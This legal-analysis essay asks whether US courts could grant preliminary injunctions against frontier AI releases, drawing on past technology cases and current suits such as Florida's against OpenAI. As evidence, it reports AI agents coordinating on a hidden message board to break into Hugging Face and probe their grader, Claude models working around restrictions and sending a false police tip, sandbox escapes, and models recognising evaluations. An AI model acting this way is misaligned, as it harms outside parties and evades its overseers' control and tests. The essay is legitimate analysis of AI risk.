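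The states took the case to the Supreme Court. The Ohio Attorney General's *Asian Carp Petition* (2011) asked whether a court must weigh each proposed measure separately, and whether a defendant can defeat a request by saying it is "considering" the measure. Wood had thought nets across two rivers were the most promising idea, but she left them to the Corps, which was considering them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012, so it answered neither question. Plaintiffs in an AI case would be wise to request several distinct measures, with evidence for each, and to press a developer that is only "considering" a delay to promise one.

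### What a judge can look at before trial

Judges relax the rules of evidence at preliminary hearings because the parties have had little time to prepare. The Supreme Court recognised in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that these hearings are usually less formal than trials and that the evidence is less complete. Federal judges can generally consider hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its contents are true, and decide how much weight to give it.

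This helps the scientists because most of the evidence about frontier models is in company reports, newspaper articles and investigations by outside researchers. At trial, a developer could object to much of that evidence as hearsay, but not to its own published risk report, because the hearsay rule doesn't protect a party from its own statements.

Courts also give new science some leniency. In the carp case, the biologist David Lodge testified about the DNA tests before his work had been peer reviewed. Wood agreed with the trial judge that the lack of peer review affected how much weight to give the testimony but was no reason to exclude it. She also noted that the agencies themselves were using the tests to decide where to look for fish. If a developer tells a judge that safety evaluations are too immature to rely on, the scientists can reply that the company relies on them whenever it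 decides to release a model.

Relaxed rules let more evidence in, but they don't reduce what the plaintiff must prove, and that burden may favor the defendant. Lichtman (2006) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that courts tend to underestimate uncertain harm because plaintiffs have to prove their losses with specificity. He was writing about losses that are hard to price, such as sales lost to a patent infringer. The problem seems worse for losses that are hard to predict, because the scientists can't give specifics about an attacker who may not yet have considered an attack.

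### AI agents that break into computers

The best evidence is for a harm that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The agents set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it, and 700 of them joined the attack. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that graded them worked.

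After this, a developer can hardly call such break-ins speculative. If OpenAI proposed to repeat the test unchanged, a judge could reasonably find another escape likely. But an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and a past injury doesn't prove a future one. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an injunction against chokeholds, because he hadn't shown that they were likely to choke him again. OpenAI would say that it has since changed its tests, and Hugging Face would have to explain why the company's agents were likely to break in again before trial.

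In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a list of incidents in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, reported by Fortune in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, but the police system marked the tip as spam.

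These incidents suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event limited to one company, and that further small trespasses are likely wherever developers give agents live internet access. However, Anthropic called the impact minimal and has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes a repeat less likely. Nothing in the report indicates a death or a loss that money couldn't cover.

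Test results can help a court estimate the likelihood of harm that hasn't yet happened. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and it used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5 was 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Even a small risk per run adds up when a popular model runs many times. If each of 100 independent runs carried a 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one escape would be about 96%. A plaintiff's expert would make this calculation. The developer's expert would answer that the company built the scenarios to invite escapes and that ordinary use is different. The judge would probably need evidence from real deployments to decide between them.

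Perez's study of some 1,400 incidents of AI harm offers a little evidence of this kind. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, and the analysis found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept. For harms involving agents or physical damage, the main obstacle was a lack of technical means to stop the system. This supports the scientists' claim that they can't count on someone stepping in once harm begins. But a collection of incidents leaves out the times when nothing went wrong, so a judge can't use it to determine how likely the next incident is.

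### Biological weapons

There is less evidence for the scientists' own fear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran the sort of experiment a judge would want to see. They randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without help from AI models, and the help made no significant difference to completing a core set of biology tasks. A developer opposing an injunction would cite this result prominently in its brief.

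The scientists can reasonably respond that the models dated from mid-2025 and were much weaker than any frontier model they would be suing over now. A study of 153 people can also miss a modest effect, and its subjects were novices, so it didn't measure the effect on a trained biologist with bad intentions. These points make the study less reassuring, but they aren't evidence that an attack is likely, and the scientists have the burden of proof.

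Developers' risk reports are more helpful to plaintiffs. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which covers weapons that already exist. In November, Anthropic judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. A company that says its own model might give serious help with a known weapon can't easily argue in court that the danger is merely speculative.

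But the classification is about what a model could help with, and several more things must happen before anyone dies. Somebody has to want to build a weapon, get past the safeguards, obtain the materials, make the weapon work and use it, all before the lawsuit ends. Even if each of those five steps had a 75% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all five would be about 24%. For any one model, the real chance of the first step alone is presumably far below 75%.

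The scientists could probably prove the second step. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company would make the same points to a judge, and they would be good ones, since a bypass shows only that misuse is possible and *Winter* requires that harm be likely. The evidence was also soon out of date, because by 1 July Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and the public model was available again.

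If a model's weights are published, an attacker could almost certainly get past its safeguards, and an attack could happen over a much longer period. A biological catastrophe is therefore more likely than with a hosted model, but the scientists would still have too little evidence about who would attempt one.

### Takeover, and experts who disagree

People who build frontier models have made alarming statements about them. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for the capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Perez notes that the signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and senior figures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within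 the next three years".

A judge should take this seriously. It shows that the fear is common among people who know the technology, and Christiano's forecast fits the timing sense of irreparable harm, since a hard lawsuit can last roughly three years. But neither statement is about a particular model. If the judge accepted a 10% chance of takeover within three years from the industry as a whole, one company's next release would account for only part of that risk. Delaying the release would reduce the risk by even less, because the other companies would carry on. The 18 other routes to the Great Lakes posed the same problem. *Winter* would not support an order, but Posner's formula still could, because even a tenth of a percentage point of takeover risk is an enormous expected loss.

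The developer would present its own forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the Hugging Face attack. An AI system also might not need to beat every profession to do terrible damage. Still, a judge probably won't find a clear showing of likely harm if one respected expert expects a high risk by 2029 and a panel puts a related milestone two decades later.

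### Tests that the model recognises

Developers usually answer such fears with safety tests. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

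The carp case raised a similar problem. Crews using nets and electric current had caught almost no carp, which the defendants found reassuring. Wood pointed out that these methods can scare fish away or miss them when there are few, so the small catch didn't prove that the water was free of carp. Likewise, a model's good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

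A model's ability to recognise a test does not show that the model is dangerous. The states had the DNA as well as the empty nets, and the scientists would need something comparable, such as records of the model misbehaving in ordinary use. Without such evidence, the model's recognising the test weakens the developer's case without strengthening the scientists'. Under *Winter*, the scientists have the burden of proof, so they would lose if the danger remained uncertain.

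So the plaintiff with the best chance of proving likely harm may be someone with a much smaller complaint. Heytens and his colleagues held that giving unauthorised people access to private records is a concrete injury even if they never misuse what they see, though the court threw out the injunction in that case. Money is a poor remedy for lost privacy, because no court can make the information private again. Someone whose medical records sat on a system that a developer's AI agents were likely to break into could argue that the harm was likely and irreparable. But an order that fits this harm would require the developer to keep its hacking tests off the open internet, and would not stop it from releasing the model.

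## What have courts done when asked to stop other feared technologies?

People have asked American judges to stop a nuclear test, a magazine article, a field trial of bacteria, a particle collider and a variety of alfalfa, each time because of harm they expected. Judges granted orders in three of the five cases, and the Supreme Court threw out one of those orders. None of the orders rested on a finding that a catastrophe was likely.

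### A bomb under an island

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's nuclear weapons, planned to explode a five-megaton warhead under Amchitka, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Eight environmental groups sued, relying mostly on the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute at issue in the sonar case. The commission had written the environmental impact statement that the act requires, but the groups argued that the commission had played down the danger.

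They were probably right. The commission had written that it expected no significant seismic effect, while other officials were warning of one in secret memos. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), the groups fought for these memos for weeks and received some on 1 November, five days before the test. In one, Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, explained that a series of smaller shocks can lead to a great earthquake. He worried that this explosion, which would register about 7 on the Richter scale, might set one off. He also thought heavily contaminated groundwater could reach the sea within ten years, while the commission thought this would probably take more than a century.

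On 3 November the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to stop the test despite what Environmental Law Reporter's *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Seaborg* (1971) calls "substantial doubt" about the impact statement. The judges thought three days was too little time to resolve the technical dispute. The week before, they had denied a similar request because they knew too little about the national security concerns to weigh them against the legal claim.

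The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case on the morning of Saturday 6 November, with the blast due that afternoon, and refused by four votes to three to stop the test. The majority gave no reasons. The dissenters would have paused the test so that the courts could first decide whether it was legal. Justice William O. Douglas added an appendix comparing the impact statement with the memos. The commission exploded the bomb on schedule, and neither a great earthquake nor a tsunami followed.

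This looked like an excellent case for a preliminary injunction. The act was irreversible and had a fixed date, the legal claim was serious, and the government's own advisers had supplied the warnings. The groups lost at least partly because they ran out of time. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that they may have lost because the trial judge cut off discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents, in August. The scientists trying to stop a frontier model could easily have the same problem. They would want the developer's internal risk assessments, and if the developer announces a release a month ahead, a dispute over those documents could take the whole month.

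### An article about the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to disclose data on the design of nuclear weapons with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Act also lets the government ask a court for an injunction. The magazine answered that its writer, Howard Morland, had used public information, and that the public needed that information to debate nuclear policy.

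Judge Robert Warren read affidavits from eminent experts on both sides. He thought about appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided that this would only give him more opinions. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), he granted the preliminary injunction, which covered only the technical passages. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article could spare a medium-sized country some blind alleys. (French physicists in the late 1930s, he noted, had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions for about a year.)

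Warren found that publication would cause direct and irreparable damage by speeding up the spread of hydrogen bombs. He was much more tentative about nuclear war, writing only that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A "disparity of risk" persuaded him, because a later court could correct a wrongful ban on the article but nobody could undo a mistake that cost lives on that scale.

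Warren treated other countries' faster progress towards the weapon as the injury, so the government didn't have to show that a nuclear war was likely. Judge Lasnik later took a similar approach to the 3D-printed gun files, treating a step before the eventual harm as the injury. The government could similarly argue that releasing the weights of a model able to help with biological weapons would damage national security as soon as people downloaded them. A private group would find this harder, because Warren was protecting the security of the United States, which was the plaintiff.

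The case is also a weak precedent. Warren wrote that he would have granted the order even without the statute, but no higher court reviewed that claim. US courts presume that orders forbidding publication are unconstitutional, and Warren believed his was the first of its kind. It kept the magazine from publishing the article for about half a year. The court's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979) records that the magazine asked Warren in June to lift the order. According to Middle Tennessee State University's online entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers then published the secret, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November.

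### Bacteria on potato plants

Some bacteria that live on crops help frost form. In the early 1980s two University of California scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, altered the genes of such bacteria to prevent this. The scientists wanted to put the altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans outdoors, hoping they would displace the natural ones. The university received money for genetic research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so it needed NIH's permission.

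NIH's advisers first backed the trial 7 to 5, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut it from six sites to one, the advisers approved it 19 to 0. NIH had approved two earlier outdoor trials, but neither took place, so this would have been the first.

Three environmental groups and two individuals sued in September 1983, fearing that the bacteria would spread and disturb the climate or the local ecology. A congressional subcommittee called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk". In May 1984, a week before the field trial was due to start, a federal judge blocked it and barred NIH from approving any others. In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (D.C. Circuit, 1985), the appeals court upheld the order blocking the field trial but lifted the wider ban.

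The appeals judges considered whether NIH had looked into the danger from the bacteria, without deciding whether the bacteria were dangerous. NIH itself had named the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in 1976. Yet the judges could find only one sentence on the subject in the record of this field trial, and the adviser had taken it almost word for word from the scientists' own application. The scientists had written that few bacteria would drift away and that those would have trouble surviving, but nobody had asked what the survivors might do.

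The court then treated the missing review as "a serious, immediate, and irreparable injury" in its own right. This rule would help the scientists, because they would not have to address how likely an attack is. It rests on a sensible idea, which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, described in 1989. He wrote that people have an instinct not to tear down what they have already built, so a review that comes after the decision may change nothing. But the rule was contested. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in a later brief that decisions like this one offer a "broader theoretical basis" for finding irreparable injury. The other side in that case complained that the Second Circuit requires actual or threatened damage to the environment.

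The university also argued that no court could enjoin it under a statute that binds only federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because a court can stop a private party from doing something it may not lawfully do without federal approval. However, the trial judge had declined to interfere with experiments that private companies submitted to NIH voluntarily. An AI developer that lets a government institute test its model before release is more like those companies. It is asking for advice and doesn't need permission, so a plaintiff could not block the release by showing that the government's tests were careless.

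Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but was annoyed that the plaintiffs had sent no comments when NIH invited the public to comment on the experiment. He thought it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits of this kind crippled genetic engineering.

In 1986 another group of plaintiffs, again including the Foundation on Economic Trends, tried to block a permit that the Environmental Protection Agency had given Advanced Genetic Sciences (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1986). They lost because the agency had followed the required procedures, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Outdoor trials of altered frost bacteria began in California in April 1987, about three years later than planned.

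### Alfalfa, and a stricter rule

Justice Douglas wrote in his Amchitka dissent that federal courts uniformly thought an injunction appropriate once a plaintiff showed a violation of the environmental review statute. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010).

Monsanto had engineered alfalfa, a crop grown mostly for hay, to survive the weedkiller Roundup. In 2005 the Department of Agriculture allowed farmers to plant it freely after only a short environmental assessment. Two growers of conventional alfalfa seed and several environmental groups sued. They feared that bees would carry the engineered gene into other fields and that customers who wanted ordinary alfalfa would go elsewhere. The harm was far from catastrophic, but it resembles an open-weight release in that nobody can reverse it once the gene has spread through a region's alfalfa.

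Judge Charles Breyer, in San Francisco, ruled in 2007 that the department should have written a full impact statement. He cancelled the department's approval and banned almost all new planting nationwide until the statement was ready. The Supreme Court overturned the planting ban by seven votes to one. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts may not presume that a missing review justifies an injunction. The plaintiff must meet the four-factor test from *eBay*, which includes showing irreparable harm. Alito thought the growers had not shown such harm, because the department might allow planting only in places far from their farms. If it allowed more, they could sue again. Planting was also unlawful even without the ban, because Breyer had cancelled the approval.

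Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought the trial judge had good reason to doubt that the department could enforce limits on planting, and there was evidence that the gene had already spread.

After this ruling, a skipped review can still give a plaintiff a good legal claim, but *Heckler*'s shortcut to irreparable harm probably no longer works in federal court. The growers did have standing, because the Court accepted that they would have to pay to test their crops and that this was a real injury even if the gene never arrived. A hospital that had to strengthen its computer defences because of a new model might make the same argument. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court denied standing to people who had spent money to guard against a speculative harm, so the hospital would still need good evidence that an attack was coming.

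The department finished its statement in December 2010 and allowed unrestricted planting a month later. In 2013 exporters turned away a Washington State farmer's hay because it tested positive for the engineered trait, so the modest harm in this case did occur, at least for him.

### Suing to save the Earth

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without lawyers, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border, where CERN, the European physics laboratory, smashes subatomic particles together. They alleged that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also described two other ways the collisions might destroy the planet, including a reaction that would turn it into a single lump of "strange" matter. CERN's safety group had found no basis for any concern.

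Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case without having to choose between them. The plaintiffs' only plausible claim was that US agencies should have written an environmental impact statement, which the statute requires only for "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), the agencies showed that they had paid $531 million towards a project costing $5.84 billion. They had helped to build 38 of about 1,890 magnets and could attend CERN's council but not vote. Gillmor held that this involvement was too small to give her jurisdiction. When she dismissed the case in September, the collider had already broken down after nine days of operation, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009).

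The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Wagner's lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider in 2010 because he lacked standing. The judges called his fear speculative and added that an order against the US agencies would not have stopped anything, since CERN controlled the collider and was not before the court. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the ruling. The collider was by then running at half its full energy, according to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*.

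Suits elsewhere were also unsuccessful. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity, a German suit failed, and the European Court of Human Rights turned down a request in a short email that gave no reasons. An American court asked to stop an AI model could likewise be unable to act if the developer is in Beijing and does no business in the United States.

### Judging the experts instead of the physics

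In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, a law professor then at the University of North Dakota, asked what a judge should have done if one of these suits had reached the science. He thought the usual methods would fail. The judge couldn't check the physics, and the experts all had a stake because they feared for either their livelihoods or their lives. Federal judges can exclude scientific testimony if nobody can test the theory behind it, but the critics' theory could be confirmed only by a disaster that killed everyone.

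Cost-benefit analysis was no more reliable. Posner had once estimated that an American collider on Long Island had a net value of minus $100 million, after subtracting the expected cost of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction over ten years. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses, the yearly benefit of the research and the value of a life, with figures he thought equally defensible, and the net value rose to $1.1 billion.

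Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine the people who say a project is safe. A judge who can't follow an equation can still ask who did the calculation, how often that field has been wrong, and what would have happened to anyone who objected. He grouped these questions under four headings: whether the theory is sound enough to rely on, whether the work contains ordinary mistakes, whether the group has fooled itself, and whether its members stand to gain.

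He found that physicists kept concluding that the collider was safe but changed their reasons. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. By 2001 some theorists thought the new collider could. Physicists then argued that any such black hole would evaporate, but a respected physicist questioned this in 2004. In 2008 CERN's safety argument came to depend partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars. Each argument may have been reasonable when physicists made it, but a judge would have grounds to wonder how long the latest one would last.

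On ordinary mistakes, Johnson borrows a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, their figure is correct only if their argument is. The full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

where *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose the experts put the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that their argument is flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is one in 10,000. The total is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

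Physicists had in fact estimated the chance that the Long Island collider would cause a catastrophe. In one safety paper, they put it below one in 5,000 on one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After another physicist, Adrian Kent, criticised their reasoning, they changed the bound to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

The safety research's lack of independence troubled Johnson most. The two main papers on whether the European collider might make a dangerous black hole were written entirely by people with ties to CERN. He thought it would be a scandal if a drug company took a medicine to market on safety work like that. He considered a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider, but he wanted a judge to hear the case.

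### How much of this works for AI?

Johnson named artificial intelligence as a possible future case, and in some ways his method fits AI better than it fits physics. Developers usually write the risk reports on their own models, and many of their employees own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed. A court could learn from emails, launch schedules and minutes whether anyone asked for more time and who overruled them. Judges already read such records in lawsuits over defective products. A court could also examine past errors, including OpenAI's failure to contain its agents before they attacked Hugging Face.

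But the groupthink argument is weaker for AI. Johnson suspected that physicists who had doubts were keeping quiet, while many people at AI companies have voiced theirs in public, so a judge has less need to guess at hidden dissent. Some people also have reasons to exaggerate the danger. A rival company may want its competitor's release delayed, and a developer may call its own model dangerous to advertise how capable it is.

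A judge in an AI case also doesn't have to rely as heavily on the experts' character, because researchers can test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon or breaks out of a sandbox. Nobody could safely test whether a collider would make a black hole that would destroy the planet. The AI tests are flawed, partly because models often recognise them, but they are still direct evidence about the model, and a judge should look at them before considering the psychology of the people who ran them.

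Johnson's proposal would also be difficult to carry out. He wants to uncover bias and self-deception through depositions and documents, but judges often decide preliminary injunctions before the parties have gathered much of either. Even after months of litigation, the Amchitka plaintiffs got their memos with only five days to spare. A judge who wanted to use Johnson's method would need to order quick, limited disclosure, perhaps just the developer's internal risk assessments and any staff objections, and pause the release for a few weeks in the meantime.

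Even with all the documents, a judge using this method would learn only how far to distrust a reassurance. The formula above used an invented figure, one in 10,000, for the risk if the experts are wrong, and Johnson's inquiry would not produce a real one. *Winter* requires a plaintiff to show that harm is likely. Evidence that the company's experts are biased doesn't show this by itself, because a developer with a careless safety team could still have a harmless model. Johnson also says that a judge could grant an injunction on any one of his four grounds. That seems too generous, because the people who understand a large project best nearly always work on it, so almost every ambitious laboratory would fail the test of independence.

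Johnson's method would be more useful alongside other evidence. If the scientists had test results suggesting a serious danger and the developer answered with its own report, his questions would help the judge decide how much weight to give that report.

### Does the pattern hold?

| Episode | Who sued | Legal ground | Injury the judges accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amchitka nuclear test, 1971 | Environmental groups | Inadequate environmental review | None | No order |
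| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | US government | Atomic Energy Act | Faster spread of the weapon | Order, until others published |
| Engineered bacteria, 1984–85 | Environmental groups and individuals | Inadequate environmental review | The missing review itself | Order, until a proper review |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008–10 | Two individuals | No environmental review | None | Dismissed |
| Engineered alfalfa, 2007–10 | Seed growers and environmental groups | Inadequate environmental review | Cost of testing crops (for standing) | Planting ban overturned, approval still cancelled |

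Plaintiffs won lasting orders when the government was suing under a statute or when an agency had neglected a required review. The order against the gun files also fits, because states sued over steps the government had skipped. Neither advantage guarantees success. The Amchitka groups had a strong complaint about the review and lost, and five states failed to get an order to keep out Asian carp.

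At least one case went the other way. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), which Johnson describes at length, a coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountain, and a railway with tracks below asked for an injunction. The trial judge refused. He thought some slipping was probable, but that a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The Sixth Circuit agreed that a disaster was unlikely but reversed him, writing, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

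The scientists should certainly cite this decision, because the plaintiff was a private company, no agency had skipped a required step, and the feared deaths were improbable. But the court can't have meant "at whatever odds" literally, since running a railway gambles with human life every day. The case also differs from one about an AI model, because the railway owned the threatened track and landslides were well understood. The decision predates *Winter* by 62 years, and a federal judge today would have to find the harm likely. A state judge might have more room to follow it.

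Five famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, so little can be concluded from how they turned out. A gamble with a 2% chance of disaster usually ends well, even if the judges were wrong to allow it. A developer's lawyer may fairly point out that no earthquake, plague or black hole followed, but that is weak evidence that the judges were right.

The bigger problem for the scientists is that environmental review depends on a federal decision. NIH had to approve the bacteria and the Department of Agriculture had to clear the alfalfa, but a private company needs no federal permission to publish a model's weights. In 2023 Congress also amended the statute to exclude private projects with little or no federal funding. A plaintiff could look for a federal connection in a research grant, the use of a government supercomputer or a permit for a data centre. The collider case suggests that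 such a connection is not enough if the government provides only a small share of the money and does not control the project. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer heavily to agencies over what a review must cover. Even if the scientists won, the project would be delayed only until an agency wrote a better review, and the agency could then approve the same project.

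Plaintiffs would have a better chance if the government restricted a model and later lifted the restriction. This happened with the gun files, and the government's temporary order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests it could happen with AI. Lifting a restriction is a federal decision, so a court can review whether officials first took the steps the law requires.

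## What are plaintiffs asking courts to do about AI now, and on what legal grounds?

Unless a model's release depends on a government decision, anyone who wants a court to stop it has to show that the developer is breaking a law. Evidence that the model is dangerous is not enough, because an injunction is a remedy for a legal wrong. Congress has never made it illegal to build a model that is too dangerous, so the people now suing AI companies rely on older laws on advertising, unfair business practices, defective products and nuisance.

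Borrowing is a problem because a court fits its order to the wrong it has found. Sixteen people sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco in June 2023 (*P.M. v. OpenAI*). They asked the court to temporarily freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products, and the products' commercial development, until the company accepted safeguards such as outside oversight. But their legal claims were mostly about OpenAI collecting personal data from the internet without permission, so if they had won, the natural remedy would have been an order about the data. They dropped the case that September, before any judge had ruled on the freeze.

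### Florida sues over a chatbot

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state court for Highlands County on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims in the complaint, which runs to more than 80 pages, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The main claim is under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection statute under which the state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation.

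Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children who were considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to stop these practices "in the State of Florida" and to end a public nuisance.

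OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in Fort Pierce. It argued that the dispute was federal because Florida had accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on collecting data from children under 13 (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida had already stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claims and cited federal statutes only to show what public policy requires. In September the federal court sent the case back, holding that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

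On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It also could not collect data from children under 13 without parental consent, or misrepresent how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is. Florida also objects to the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to the way it prolongs conversations. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants the restriction on development to bind Altman too, which would expose him personally to punishment for contempt.

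The request on development goes much further than the orders judges granted concerning two OpenAI product names and one user's account. No ruling on it had been reported by early December.

### Would training a new model break Florida law?

Most of Florida's requests fit the consumer statute well. If OpenAI deceives parents about ChatGPT's safety or collects children's data unfairly, a judge can order it to stop.

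The ban on developing new models is much harder to connect to deception. If OpenAI put a notice on every page saying that its models make serious mistakes and might one day be catastrophic, Floridians would no longer be deceived about that, and OpenAI could go on training its next model. The statute also covers "unfair" practices, a vaguer category in which Florida courts consider whether conduct offends public policy or substantially injures consumers. Florida could argue that building a powerful model without adequate guardrails is unfair, but a model that nobody outside the company has used has not been part of any consumer transaction.

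Negligence and product liability are no better suited to the job. Both exist mainly to compensate people a defendant has already injured.

That leaves public nuisance, the claim the five states made in the carp case. Florida relies on it heavily in the motion, calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report. Nuisance law has the advantage of addressing danger to the public rather than dishonesty towards customers. An attorney general can also sue over a public nuisance without having suffered any injury.

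The state may have to revise its complaint first. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes the June version's claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance "by releasing ChatGPT in Florida without proper safeguards". Releasing a chatbot in Florida is a different act from training a new model in another state, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which Florida now cites, happened in July, after the state sued. Courts generally expect an order before trial to be of the same kind as the order the plaintiff could win at the end. Florida can ask to amend its complaint to fix this, but OpenAI has good reason to raise the problem.

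Judges also disagree about whether the maker of a lawful product can be liable for a public nuisance. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. California courts have been more receptive to such claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous.

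Florida precedent poses a problem for Uthmeier. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued to make gun manufacturers change their designs and business practices. A Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, which it saw as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI could raise the same objection to a request for "third-party approved" guardrails that no legislature has required.

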